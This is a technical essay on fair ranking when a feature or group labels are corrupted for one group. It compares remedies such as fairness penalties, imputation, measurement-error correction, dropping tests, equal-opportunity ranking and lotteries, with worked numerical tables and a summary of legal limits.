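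This fits a general bound in *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2022). If there are two groups, a yes-or-no decision, and labeling errors unrelated to that decision, the measured disparity is off by at most the true disparity times the sum of the two error rates. Here the error rates are 31% and 3%, which add up to about the missing third of the disparity.

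Random errors of this kind shrink every average gap by the same proportion, so a measured gap of zero still means a true gap of zero. Under a rule of equal average exposure, the penalty therefore has the right target but is weaker, and a larger λ can compensate. The team is more likely to go wrong if it sets a fixed limit on the gap, because a measured gap of 0.05 would correspond to a true gap of 0.075.

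### Errors related to the outcome

Teams often infer group membership from names, addresses or photographs, and the resulting errors are rarely random. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two neighborhoods of 100 loan applicants each. The high-income neighborhood has 70 applicants from group a and 30 from group b, and the low-income one has the reverse. The lender approves everyone in the high-income neighborhood and no one in the other. The true approval rates are 70% for group a and 30% for group b, a gap of 40 percentage points. An auditor who assigns every applicant to the larger group in their neighborhood would calculate a gap of 100 points.

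In the second example, the lender favors group b within each neighborhood but approves more people in the high-income neighborhood. The true gap is 10 points and the estimated gap is 46. US regulators used a related method, based on surnames and addresses, in a case that led to a $98 million fine for a car-loan company. Critics argued that the method overstated the disparity.

Inferred group labels can also hide a disparity. When Zhu and colleagues inferred race from last names in COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, the measured disparity was 0.02, although the true one was above 0.10. The inferred labels also made one type of model look fairer than another when it was actually less fair.

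A ranker trained on inferred groups learns to equalize exposure between those inferred groups. If the inference relies on neighborhood, the penalty applies to differences in exposure between neighborhoods, and the ranker may learn to use any feature related to neighborhood to reduce it.

Using probabilities instead of definite labels might improve the estimate. An applicant could count as 70% group a and 30% group b, for example. In the first lending example, this gives the correct answer of 40 points. In the second it gives 18, which is still too high but much closer than 46. However, Chen and colleagues show that the method is guaranteed to be accurate only if the outcome doesn't depend on true group after accounting for the proxy. A corrupted feature violates that condition because it lowers the exposure of true minority items whatever their recorded group. In the synthetic dataset with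 10% random errors, using probabilities would reduce the measured gap to 0.09, which is even further from the true 0.17 than the gap measured with definite labels.

The better correction in that case is to estimate how often the labels are wrong and scale the measured gap back up. Zhu and colleagues estimate the error rate by comparing the predictions of three inference models, without knowing anyone's true group. This worked in their tests with models that were only about 69% accurate. A more direct check is to ask a random sample of people for their group, then calculate the disparity once with their answers and once with the inferred labels. If the labels are wrong more often near the top of the rankings than near the bottom, the errors are related to exposure, and no single scaling factor will correct them.

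### Tests of fair ranking with faulty groups

*When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference* (Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson, 2021) tested how such errors affect the proportional reordering method that LinkedIn reported in 2019. It began with simulations that used six population mixes and inference accuracies from 10% to 100%. Fairness declined as accuracy did, and for some combinations, the reordered ranking was less fair than the original.

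They then used real rankings of 3,251 chess players, 3,308 startup founders and 1,115 equestrian athletes. The reference labels were self-reported sex and crowd workers' judgments of race from photographs. Four of the five tools inferred groups from names, and one used faces. On the chess data, all the rankings based on inferred groups were much less fair than the one based on the reference labels, and one was worse than no correction. On the equestrian data, they came closer to the reference ranking on average, although some groups were still disadvantaged.

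In the chess ranking, a tool labeled 15 White men and two Asian men as Hispanic, and three Hispanic men as White. The algorithm filled some of the positions reserved for Hispanic men with the mislabeled players, so actual Hispanic men were less represented than in the original ranking. The rankings' nDCG was unaffected, so a team that monitored only ranking quality would not have noticed the problem. Ghosh and colleagues advise against using inferred groups for fair ranking unless the inferences are extremely accurate.

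*Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes* (Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2022) accounts for the uncertainty instead. Its method assumes that each item has a known probability of belonging to each group and that one item's membership is independent of another's. It limits the expected number of items from each group among the top k, for every k, with some slack for chance. The slack has to be large near the top of the ranking because, for example, two items that each have an even chance of belonging to either group will belong to the same one half the time, whatever their order. As a proportion of the limit, the slack shrinks roughly as one over the square root of k, and Mehrotra and Vishnoi prove that no method can do much better.

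In a simulation, each method selected the top 25 of 500 items. The inferred labels were wrong for 40% of the items labeled as minority and 10% of those labeled as majority. On a measure of equal representation where 1 is the best possible score, sorting by relevance alone scored 0.75. Under strict limits, three fair-ranking algorithms that treated the inferred labels as correct, including Singh and Joachims' from 2018, scored 0.68 or less. The new method scored about 0.81 and kept at least 98% of the maximum usefulness.

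Relying on faulty group labels doesn't always make a ranking worse. On a dataset of chess players divided into four groups by sex and race, every fair-ranking method beat plain sorting. The new method scored about 0.67 and the three others about 0.61. The group probabilities given to the new method were badly wrong, since only 31% of the players rated more than 75% likely to be non-White men actually were.

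The methods in both papers reorder finished lists, so a person with the wrong label is directly treated as a member of the wrong group. A group-blind ranker uses the labels only in training, where they affect everyone through the shared weights. Individual mistakes should matter less there, but systematic ones will still distort what the ranker learns. In either case, items near the top should be labeled most carefully because they receive most of the exposure.

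### When the data change after training

A trained ranker keeps its weights until someone retrains it, but the data may change in the meantime. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) describes a healthcare provider whose records marked only 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 as vaccinated. The actual rate among adults in the region was between 75.7% and 90.3%. The recorded rate was probably lower because many people got their shots elsewhere. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded rate would jump without any change in patients' health.

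The table shows how two such changes would affect the rankers discussed here. In the first, someone repairs x₂ for the minority. In the second, the minority's x₂ stays zero and the same fault spreads to another group, which used to be part of the majority and carries the tag as often as the majority does.

| Ranker | Minority item outranks majority item, now | Same, after the repair | All pairs in the right order after the repair | Newly affected item outranks unaffected majority item |
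|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 17% | 50% | 100% | 17% |
| x₂ discounted to a quarter | 39% | 50% | 83% | 39% |
| x₂ ignored | 50% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Equal weights, plus 2.3 for the tag | 50% | 74% | 82% | 22% |
| Negative weight on x₂ (−0.25) | 61% | 50% | 67% | 61% |

Discounting x₂ still works well under either change. After the repair, the ranker is fair but less accurate than it could be, since it still gives little weight to a feature that has become reliable. If the fault spreads to another group, that group gets the same protection as the minority, even though the team never included it in the penalty. The ranker that rewards the tag fails in both cases, because it overcompensates the minority after the repair and does little for the new group, which mostly lacks the tag.

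Zhou and colleagues show that a model can perform badly when the pattern of missing values changes after training. Suppose two features record the same quality, and in the training data the first is nearly always missing and stored as zero, while the second is nearly always present. A linear model learns to rely on the second. If the pattern then reverses, its predictions become no better than guessing the average for everyone, and in other examples they are far worse. Zhou and colleagues assume that values go missing at random, regardless of group. They also show that the best predictor stays the same when the pattern changes if the data record which values are missing, and if values go missing either at random or in a way that depends only on fully recorded features.

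The exposure gap can change because merit has changed, so a change in the gap doesn't prove that a feature has changed. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) analyzes a classifier that stays fixed while the share of qualified people in one group rises or falls. Suppose the classifier accepts 80% of qualified people and 20% of unqualified people in both groups. If half of each group is qualified, it accepts 50% of each. If the qualified share of one group later rises to 70%, it accepts 62% of that group and 50% of the other, although its acceptance rates for qualified and unqualified people are the same as before.

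That result assumes that the features of qualified and unqualified people stay the same within each group, but a repair or a new fault would change them. A team can therefore tell the two causes apart by comparing the ranker's scores over time for items with the same relevance label and the same group. If those scores hold steady while the exposure gap changes, the mix of relevant items has probably changed. If the scores shift for one group, its features have probably changed.

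The gap between groups can narrow even as a model gets worse. *Emerging algorithmic bias* followed models of surgical risk over ten years. Predictions of pneumonia after surgery became less accurate for both sexes, but more so for men, which made the model look fairer between men and women. The hospital readmission model's performance also declined, but the differences between racial groups stayed stable. A team should therefore track each group's results as well as the difference between them.

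Relevance labels for new items may take months to arrive, so checks on the inputs usually give the earliest warning. For each important feature, the team can track the share of zeros and the average by group, including groups that the penalty doesn't cover. A sudden fall in the minority's share of zeros would show that x₂ had been repaired, and a rise in another group's share would show that the fault had spread. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a review of medical AI, reports evidence that shifts in calibration can appear before delayed measures of discrimination show a problem. It also notes that repeated checks need a correction for false alarms.

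The team can also simulate such changes before launch. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) simulates a population with different group sizes by reweighting existing records, without retraining the model. Similarly, the team can set a corrupted feature to zero for another group in the test data and rank the items again. To simulate a repair, the team needs the true values for at least a sample of the affected items.

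## Repairing or replacing the feature instead of discounting it

A fairness penalty lowers a corrupted feature's weight for every item, including those it measures correctly. A team that knows which feature is corrupted can instead drop it, correct its values or collect better ones. The choice depends mainly on whether the corruption destroyed information. If the corruption lowered values by a constant amount or proportion, the team can fully reverse it, but it can't recover individual values that were replaced with zeros or remove random noise from a single measurement.

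### Options for the zeroed feature

The table compares four ways to treat x₂ in Singh and Joachims' synthetic dataset. The values are new calculations for lists of eight majority and two minority items sorted by x₁ + x₂, again without the cap on relevance. Because the groups are equally relevant, a minority item should come first in 20% of lists.

| Treatment of x₂ | Minority exposure as a share of majority exposure | Lists with a minority item first | Majority pairs in the right order | All pairs in the right order |
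|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left at zero for the minority | 66% | under 0.1% | 100% | 88% |
| Dropped for everyone | 100% | 20% | 75% | 75% |
| Filled in with 1.5 for the minority | 93% | 9% | 100% | 93% |
| True values collected | 100% | 20% | 100% | 100% |

Dropping x₂ gives both groups the same distribution of scores. But x₁ and x₂ contribute equally to the variance in relevance, so the share of that variance the ranker can explain within the majority falls from 100% to 50%. The order within the minority doesn't improve, because x₁ alone determines it with or without x₂. Dropping a feature is therefore most attractive when the feature adds little accuracy for anyone, as with the review counts on WANDS.

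Filling in the average, 1.5, keeps majority items in perfect order and gives a minority item an even chance of outranking a random majority item. But one majority item in eight still scores above the minority's maximum of 4.5, so no minority item can come first in the roughly two-thirds of lists that contain such an item.

The team can take the figure of 1.5 from the majority's average if it assumes that the groups are alike. With sound labels, it can instead estimate the figure from minority items, whose relevance exceeds their x₁ by 1.5 on average. The estimate would typically be off by about 0.2 points with 20 labeled minority items and by about 0.06 with 200.

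A group-blind ranker can use this method too, because a rule like "replace every zero with 1.5" doesn't use group membership. The rule stops applying to an item as soon as someone records its true value. But the database has to distinguish a missing value from a true zero. And if people can choose whether to fill in a field, anyone whose true value is below average gains by leaving it blank.

### Separate models or intercepts by group

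A team that is allowed to use group membership in the live ranker can fit a separate regression for each group, or one regression with a separate intercept for each. In the synthetic dataset, both methods produce the same scores as filling in the average.

The methods give different weights when a feature is noisy for only one group. Suppose the minority's x₂ contained random error with the same variance as the true values. Separate regressions would give x₂ a weight of 1 for the majority and 0.5 for the minority. A single regression with separate intercepts but shared weights would give it 0.83 for everyone, which is too low for the majority and too high for the minority.

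Fitting each group separately is risky when the labels are biased. If judges label every minority item at 0.7 times its true relevance, the minority's regression becomes 1.05 + 0.7x₁, which can't exceed 3.15. The 45% of majority items that score higher than that would outrank every possible minority item.

A group adjustment can also outlast the problem it corrects. Khani and Liang consider two groups whose true values become alike after training. The gap in average errors disappears immediately for a regression that ignores group membership, while one that uses it keeps applying the old difference until enough new data accumulate. Similarly, if someone repaired the minority's x₂ but the ranker kept adding 1.5 points, a minority item would outrank a random majority item 80% of the time.

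Lipton and colleagues show that separate thresholds for each group remain the most accurate choice for accept-or-reject decisions, even if the team adds a "do no harm" condition. Under this condition, everyone in the disadvantaged group whom the original model accepted stays accepted. The group-blind method in their hair-length simulation did not guarantee this.

### Correcting for measurement error

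To correct for noise, a team first needs to know how large it is, which it can estimate by measuring some items twice. If the two errors are independent, the variance of the noise is half the variance of the difference between the measurements. The team should estimate the noise separately for each group.

Dividing a regression's slope by the feature's reliability recovers the true relationship between relevance and the quality the feature is meant to measure. This is useful for research but not for ranking, because the live ranker still receives noisy values and the corrected slope would give them too much weight. Ranking instead requires the best estimate of each candidate's quality.

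Garg, Li and Monachou (2020), in *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access*, give a formula for this estimate when a candidate has several features. They assume that quality has the same normal distribution in both groups, and that each feature equals quality plus independent, normally distributed error, whose average and variance can differ by group:

estimate = [mean × P₀ + Σ (feature − average error) × P] / (P₀ + Σ P)

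Here P is a feature's precision for the candidate's group, calculated as one divided by the variance of the feature's noise. P₀ is one divided by the variance of quality. The formula removes each feature's average error and gives more weight to precise features.

Suppose quality has mean 0 and variance 1. A candidate has a test score of 1.5 and an interview score of 0.5, but interviewers are known to underrate the candidate's group by 0.5, so the corrected interview score is 1.0. If both features have a noise variance of 1, the estimate is (1.5 + 1.0) / 3 = 0.83. If both noise variances were 0.25, the estimate would be 1.11.

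Garg and colleagues' main technical point is that a decision maker with full knowledge of the errors can correct for bias but not for unequal noise, so strong candidates from the noisier group still get lower estimates.

If nobody knows how large the noise is, a simple alternative is to select the same share of each group. Under the assumptions described earlier, this raises the average quality of the people selected compared with ranking by raw scores. Emelianov and colleagues also analyze weaker rules, such as requiring one group's selection rate to be at least four-fifths of the other's. These rules never lower average quality relative to raw scores, but they improve it less than equal rates do. If the decision maker already uses best estimates, equal rates may lower average quality.

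### When dropping a noisy test score helps

Garg and colleagues apply their formula to a selective college deciding whether to require a standardized test. The test adds information about applicants, but some students can't take it and so can't apply. The college cares about the average skill of the students it admits and about the disadvantaged group's share of places.

If everyone can take the test, dropping it always lowers the average skill of admitted students in both groups. The effect on the disadvantaged group's share of places depends on the other features. The college can calculate what fraction of the variance in skill its features explain in each group, with and without the test. The disadvantaged group's share rises only if dropping the test brings the ratio of the two groups' fractions closer to 1.

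In the synthetic dataset, the features explain all of the variance in relevance within the majority and half of it within the minority. Dropping x₂ helps the minority because the remaining features explain only half of the variance in the majority too. Supporters of admissions tests describe the opposite situation, in which colleges already know a lot about applicants from familiar schools and need the test to learn about everyone else.

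The next table gives a numerical example of that situation, calculated from their model. Groups A and B are the same size, skill has a variance of 1, and the college can admit 10% of all students. The features other than the test have a total precision of 2 for group A and 0.5 for group B. The test has a precision of 1 for both groups.

| Policy | Group B's share of places | Average skill of admitted students |
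|---|---|---|
| Test required, everyone can take it | 44% | 1.44 |
| Test required, two-thirds of group B can take it | 35% | 1.39 |
| Test required, half of group B can take it | 29% | 1.35 |
| Test dropped | 31% | 1.25 |

Without the test, the features explain 67% of the variance in skill for group A, down from 75%, and 33% for group B, down from 60%. Dropping the test therefore reduces the number of group B students admitted, unless fewer than about 55% of the group's members can take the test. Below that level, group B gains places but the average skill of admitted students falls.

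Dropping a different test could be better on both counts. If a test adds almost no information but keeps many good students from applying, removing it enlarges the applicant pool and loses little information. Garg and colleagues prove that such thresholds exist in general. Using application and transcript data from the University of Texas at Austin, they found realistic settings in which dropping the test improved every measure and others in which it worsened every measure.

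Access to the test is a real problem. Joshua Hyman found that for every ten poor students who score college-ready on the SAT or ACT, another five would do so but take neither test. By that estimate, two-thirds of the poor students who could score college-ready take a test, and in the example above, that level of access is still high enough to favor keeping the test.

The features that remain may also be more biased than the one the college drops. Garg and colleagues cite evidence that the content of application essays is more strongly related to household income than SAT scores are, and that letter writers give weaker recommendations to women. A team that drops a feature should therefore repeat its tests on the features that gain weight.

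Applicants' choices complicate the decision further. Suppose a popular college requires the test and a less popular one doesn't. Some students who expect the less popular college to reject them will take the test, since it is their only chance of a place. Some stronger students will skip it because they already have a safe option. The popular college can then end up with less skilled students than the less popular one. Similarly, a job site that requires an extra assessment could lose strong applicants to other sites.

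In the model, the college knows exactly how biased and noisy every feature is, and in the basic version, access to the test is unrelated to skill. Real colleges know less, so the results describe the best any college could do with its features.

### Collecting the missing information

An institution can make the test easier to take instead of choosing between a useful test and a larger pool. Garg and colleagues point to US states that require the SAT or ACT for all public school students, pay the fee and offer the test at more convenient times. In the example above, giving all of group B access to the test, rather than half, would raise the group's share of places from 29% to 44% and also raise average skill.

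Another option is to find a different measure that works for the affected group. When MIT reinstated its testing requirement in 2022, it argued that scores help identify disadvantaged students who have no access to advanced coursework. These are largely the students whose AP fields are empty. In the synthetic dataset, x₁ explains half the variance in relevance within the minority. A new feature that captured half the variance in the minority's true x₂ would raise that share to 75%.

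Collecting true values is expensive, but a team may not need all of them. Suppose it has 800 majority and 200 minority items and wants to find those with a true relevance above 4.5. The 100 minority items with an x₁ below 1.5 can't reach that level whatever their x₂, so the team can find every relevant minority item by checking only the other 100, starting with the highest x₁.

### Equal-opportunity ranking

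Sometimes the information isn't available in time, but people will review the top candidates before making a decision. Rastogi and Joachims designed a rule called equal-opportunity ranking for this case.

Their example has 12,000 applicants for 500 places. The model gives 1,000 of the 10,000 majority applicants a 0.9 probability of being qualified and the other 9,000 a probability of 0.01. It has so little information about the 2,000 minority applicants that it gives each of them 0.1. If reviewers start with the highest probabilities, they can expect to find 900 qualified people before they reach the first minority applicant, so the places will be filled before any of the roughly 200 qualified minority applicants are reviewed.

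Equal-opportunity ranking requires the list to contain, at every cutoff, the same expected fraction of each group's qualified candidates. To build the list, an algorithm sorts each group by probability of being qualified, then repeatedly adds whichever group's top remaining candidate keeps the two fractions closest.

The new calculations in this table show the cost of the rule when reviewers stop after finding 500 qualified people.

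| Order of review | Applications reviewed | Qualified majority applicants found | Qualified minority applicants found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability first | 556 | 500 | 0 |
| Equal-opportunity ranking | about 1,300 | 416 | 84 |
| Random order | about 5,040 | 416 | 84 |

Under equal-opportunity ranking, reviewers find 42% of the qualified people in each group, but they must read more than twice as many applications as they would under ranking by probability. Most of the extra work comes from minority applicants, only one in ten of whom is qualified.

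The extra work is smaller when the ranker has some information about the minority. In the pool of 1,000 items above, an item counts as relevant if its true relevance exceeds 4.5. The model can identify the 100 relevant majority items with certainty. It gives each minority item a probability of being relevant that rises with x₁ but is at most 0.5. Reviewers would need to check about 79 items to find half of the relevant items in each group, compared with 63 to find the same number by checking only majority items.

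#### Calibration within groups

The rule assumes that the model's probabilities are calibrated within each group. For example, 10% of the minority applicants given a probability of 0.1 should be qualified. A ranker trained on a corrupted feature is often miscalibrated within groups, so the team may need to recalibrate its scores separately for each group, using trusted labels.

If the model or biased labels lower every minority applicant's probability by the same proportion, such as by half, the ranking doesn't change, because the group's total and the part of it above the cutoff fall by that same proportion. Uneven errors can change the ranking. For instance, if the model underrates only the strongest minority applicants, the algorithm will move too many minority applicants towards the top to make up the difference.

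Rastogi and Joachims also assume that reviewers judge every application correctly and without bias, which seems optimistic for college admissions or hiring. The rule keeps the model's order within each group, so it can't help a strong minority candidate whom the model ranks below weaker candidates from the same group. But it sends more of the group's applications to reviewers, whose decisions provide labels for training a better model.

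#### Test results

In simulations, they compared the rule with several alternatives on two groups of about 30 candidates, with about 15 in each group expected to be relevant. The table shows results for large and small differences in how certain the model was about the two groups. The gap is the difference between the fractions of relevant candidates found in each group, summed over all cutoffs. Usefulness is how much better a ranking finds relevant candidates than a random order does.

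| Ranking rule | Gap, large difference | Usefulness, large difference | Gap, small difference | Usefulness, small difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-opportunity | 1.07 | 10.44 | 1.02 | 14.58 |
| Highest probability first | 15.41 | 12.11 | 2.63 | 14.62 |
| Representation by group size | 11.09 | 10.07 | 2.42 | 14.49 |
| Exposure in proportion to estimated merit | 9.23 | 11.59 | 3.26 | 14.62 |
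| Random | 5.96 | 0 | 6.49 | 0 |

Equal-opportunity ranking had by far the smallest gap and kept 86% of the usefulness of sorting by probability, even when the model was much less certain about one group. The rule was designed to minimize that gap, so the small loss of usefulness is the more informative result.

The exposure rule's large gap shows the risk of using average exposure as the only measure of success. The rule mostly put group A's near-certain successes at the top and its near-certain failures at the bottom, with group B in the middle. Average exposure was equal, but reviewers who stopped partway down would have found far more of group A's relevant candidates than of group B's.

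They also tested the rule on US census records from Alabama and New York, where the model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. The gap stayed close to zero when measured against people's actual incomes, including in a test with four racial groups. In an audit of Amazon search results, the logged rankings departed further from equal opportunity at some cutoffs, possibly in favor of Amazon's own brands. The audit doesn't prove favoritism, because Amazon's real ranker may have used information the researchers' model lacked.

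### Lotteries

Rastogi and Joachims justify their rule by comparing it to a lottery. If reviewers read applications in random order, every qualified applicant has the same chance of being reviewed, regardless of group. Equal-opportunity ranking keeps this equality between groups on average while using the information the model has.

A lottery is easiest to justify when the model can't tell candidates apart. In the 12,000-applicant example, reviewers have time for about 840 of the 2,000 minority applicants, and the model gives no reason to prefer any of them. Alphabetical order would be just as arbitrary, and the same people would miss out on review every time. Drawing lots gives all 2,000 a chance of being reviewed without lowering the expected number of qualified people found.

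A lottery over the whole pool wastes information, as the 5,040 reviews in the example show. A single draw can also be lopsided. In a randomly ordered list of ten items with two from the minority group, both minority items land in the bottom half 22% of the time. This is why random order, although fair on average, has a larger gap than equal-opportunity ranking in the simulations.

Some objections to lotteries go beyond efficiency. Rejected applicants may reasonably want a decision based on their merits, and a lottery gives them no reason they can respond to. An institution that relies on lotteries may also have less incentive to collect better information. These objections are weaker when the lottery only breaks near-ties and the institution is already looking for ways to assess the group better.

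### Legal limits on group data

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employment decisions based on characteristics such as race and sex. Adding points for a group when ranking job applicants is therefore legally risky, and a 1991 amendment bars employers from adjusting employment test scores by race or sex. The law is less clear about using group data only in training. Lipton and colleagues argued in 2017 that a model that can infer group membership from other features should be as suspect as one that receives it directly. The Supreme Court ended race-based affirmative action in college admissions in 2023, but colleges can still consider which courses an applicant's school offers.

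The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, widened the permission to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias. The permission previously covered only providers of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes hiring tools. It now extends to companies that use such systems and to other AI systems. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, the processing must be strictly necessary and other data must be inadequate for the purpose. The company must also restrict access to the data and delete it after correcting the bias. These conditions suit audits and training better than a live ranker that needs everyone's group for every search. The article doesn't authorize treating groups differently in the ranking itself, which remains subject to discrimination law.

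### Choosing a remedy

The table lists a remedy for each kind of corruption. Any remedy that requires group data is an option only where the law allows that use. When more than one row applies, collecting better information is usually preferable if the team can afford it.

| Type of corruption | Data available | Preferred remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or set to zero for one group | True values obtainable | Collect them, starting with items that could reach the top |
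| Missing or set to zero for one group | Sound labels, and missing values distinguishable from true zeros | Fill in the estimated average, and use equal-opportunity ranking if people review the results |
| Missing or set to zero for one group | Sound labels, but missing values look like true zeros and group is known only in training | Train with a fairness penalty |
| Too low by a constant amount or proportion | Size of the error known, and group available when ranking | Reverse the error |
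| Too low by a constant amount or proportion | Sound labels, but group known only in training | Train with a fairness penalty, or drop the feature if it adds little accuracy |
| Noisier for one group | Repeated measurements, and group available when ranking | Calculate best estimates, then use equal-opportunity ranking |
| Noisier for one group | Size of the noise unknown, but group available when ranking | Select equal shares of each group |
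| Noisier for one group | Group known only in training | Add a feature that measures the group more precisely |
| Any of these | Labels probably biased too | Obtain trustworthy labels for a sample before choosing |
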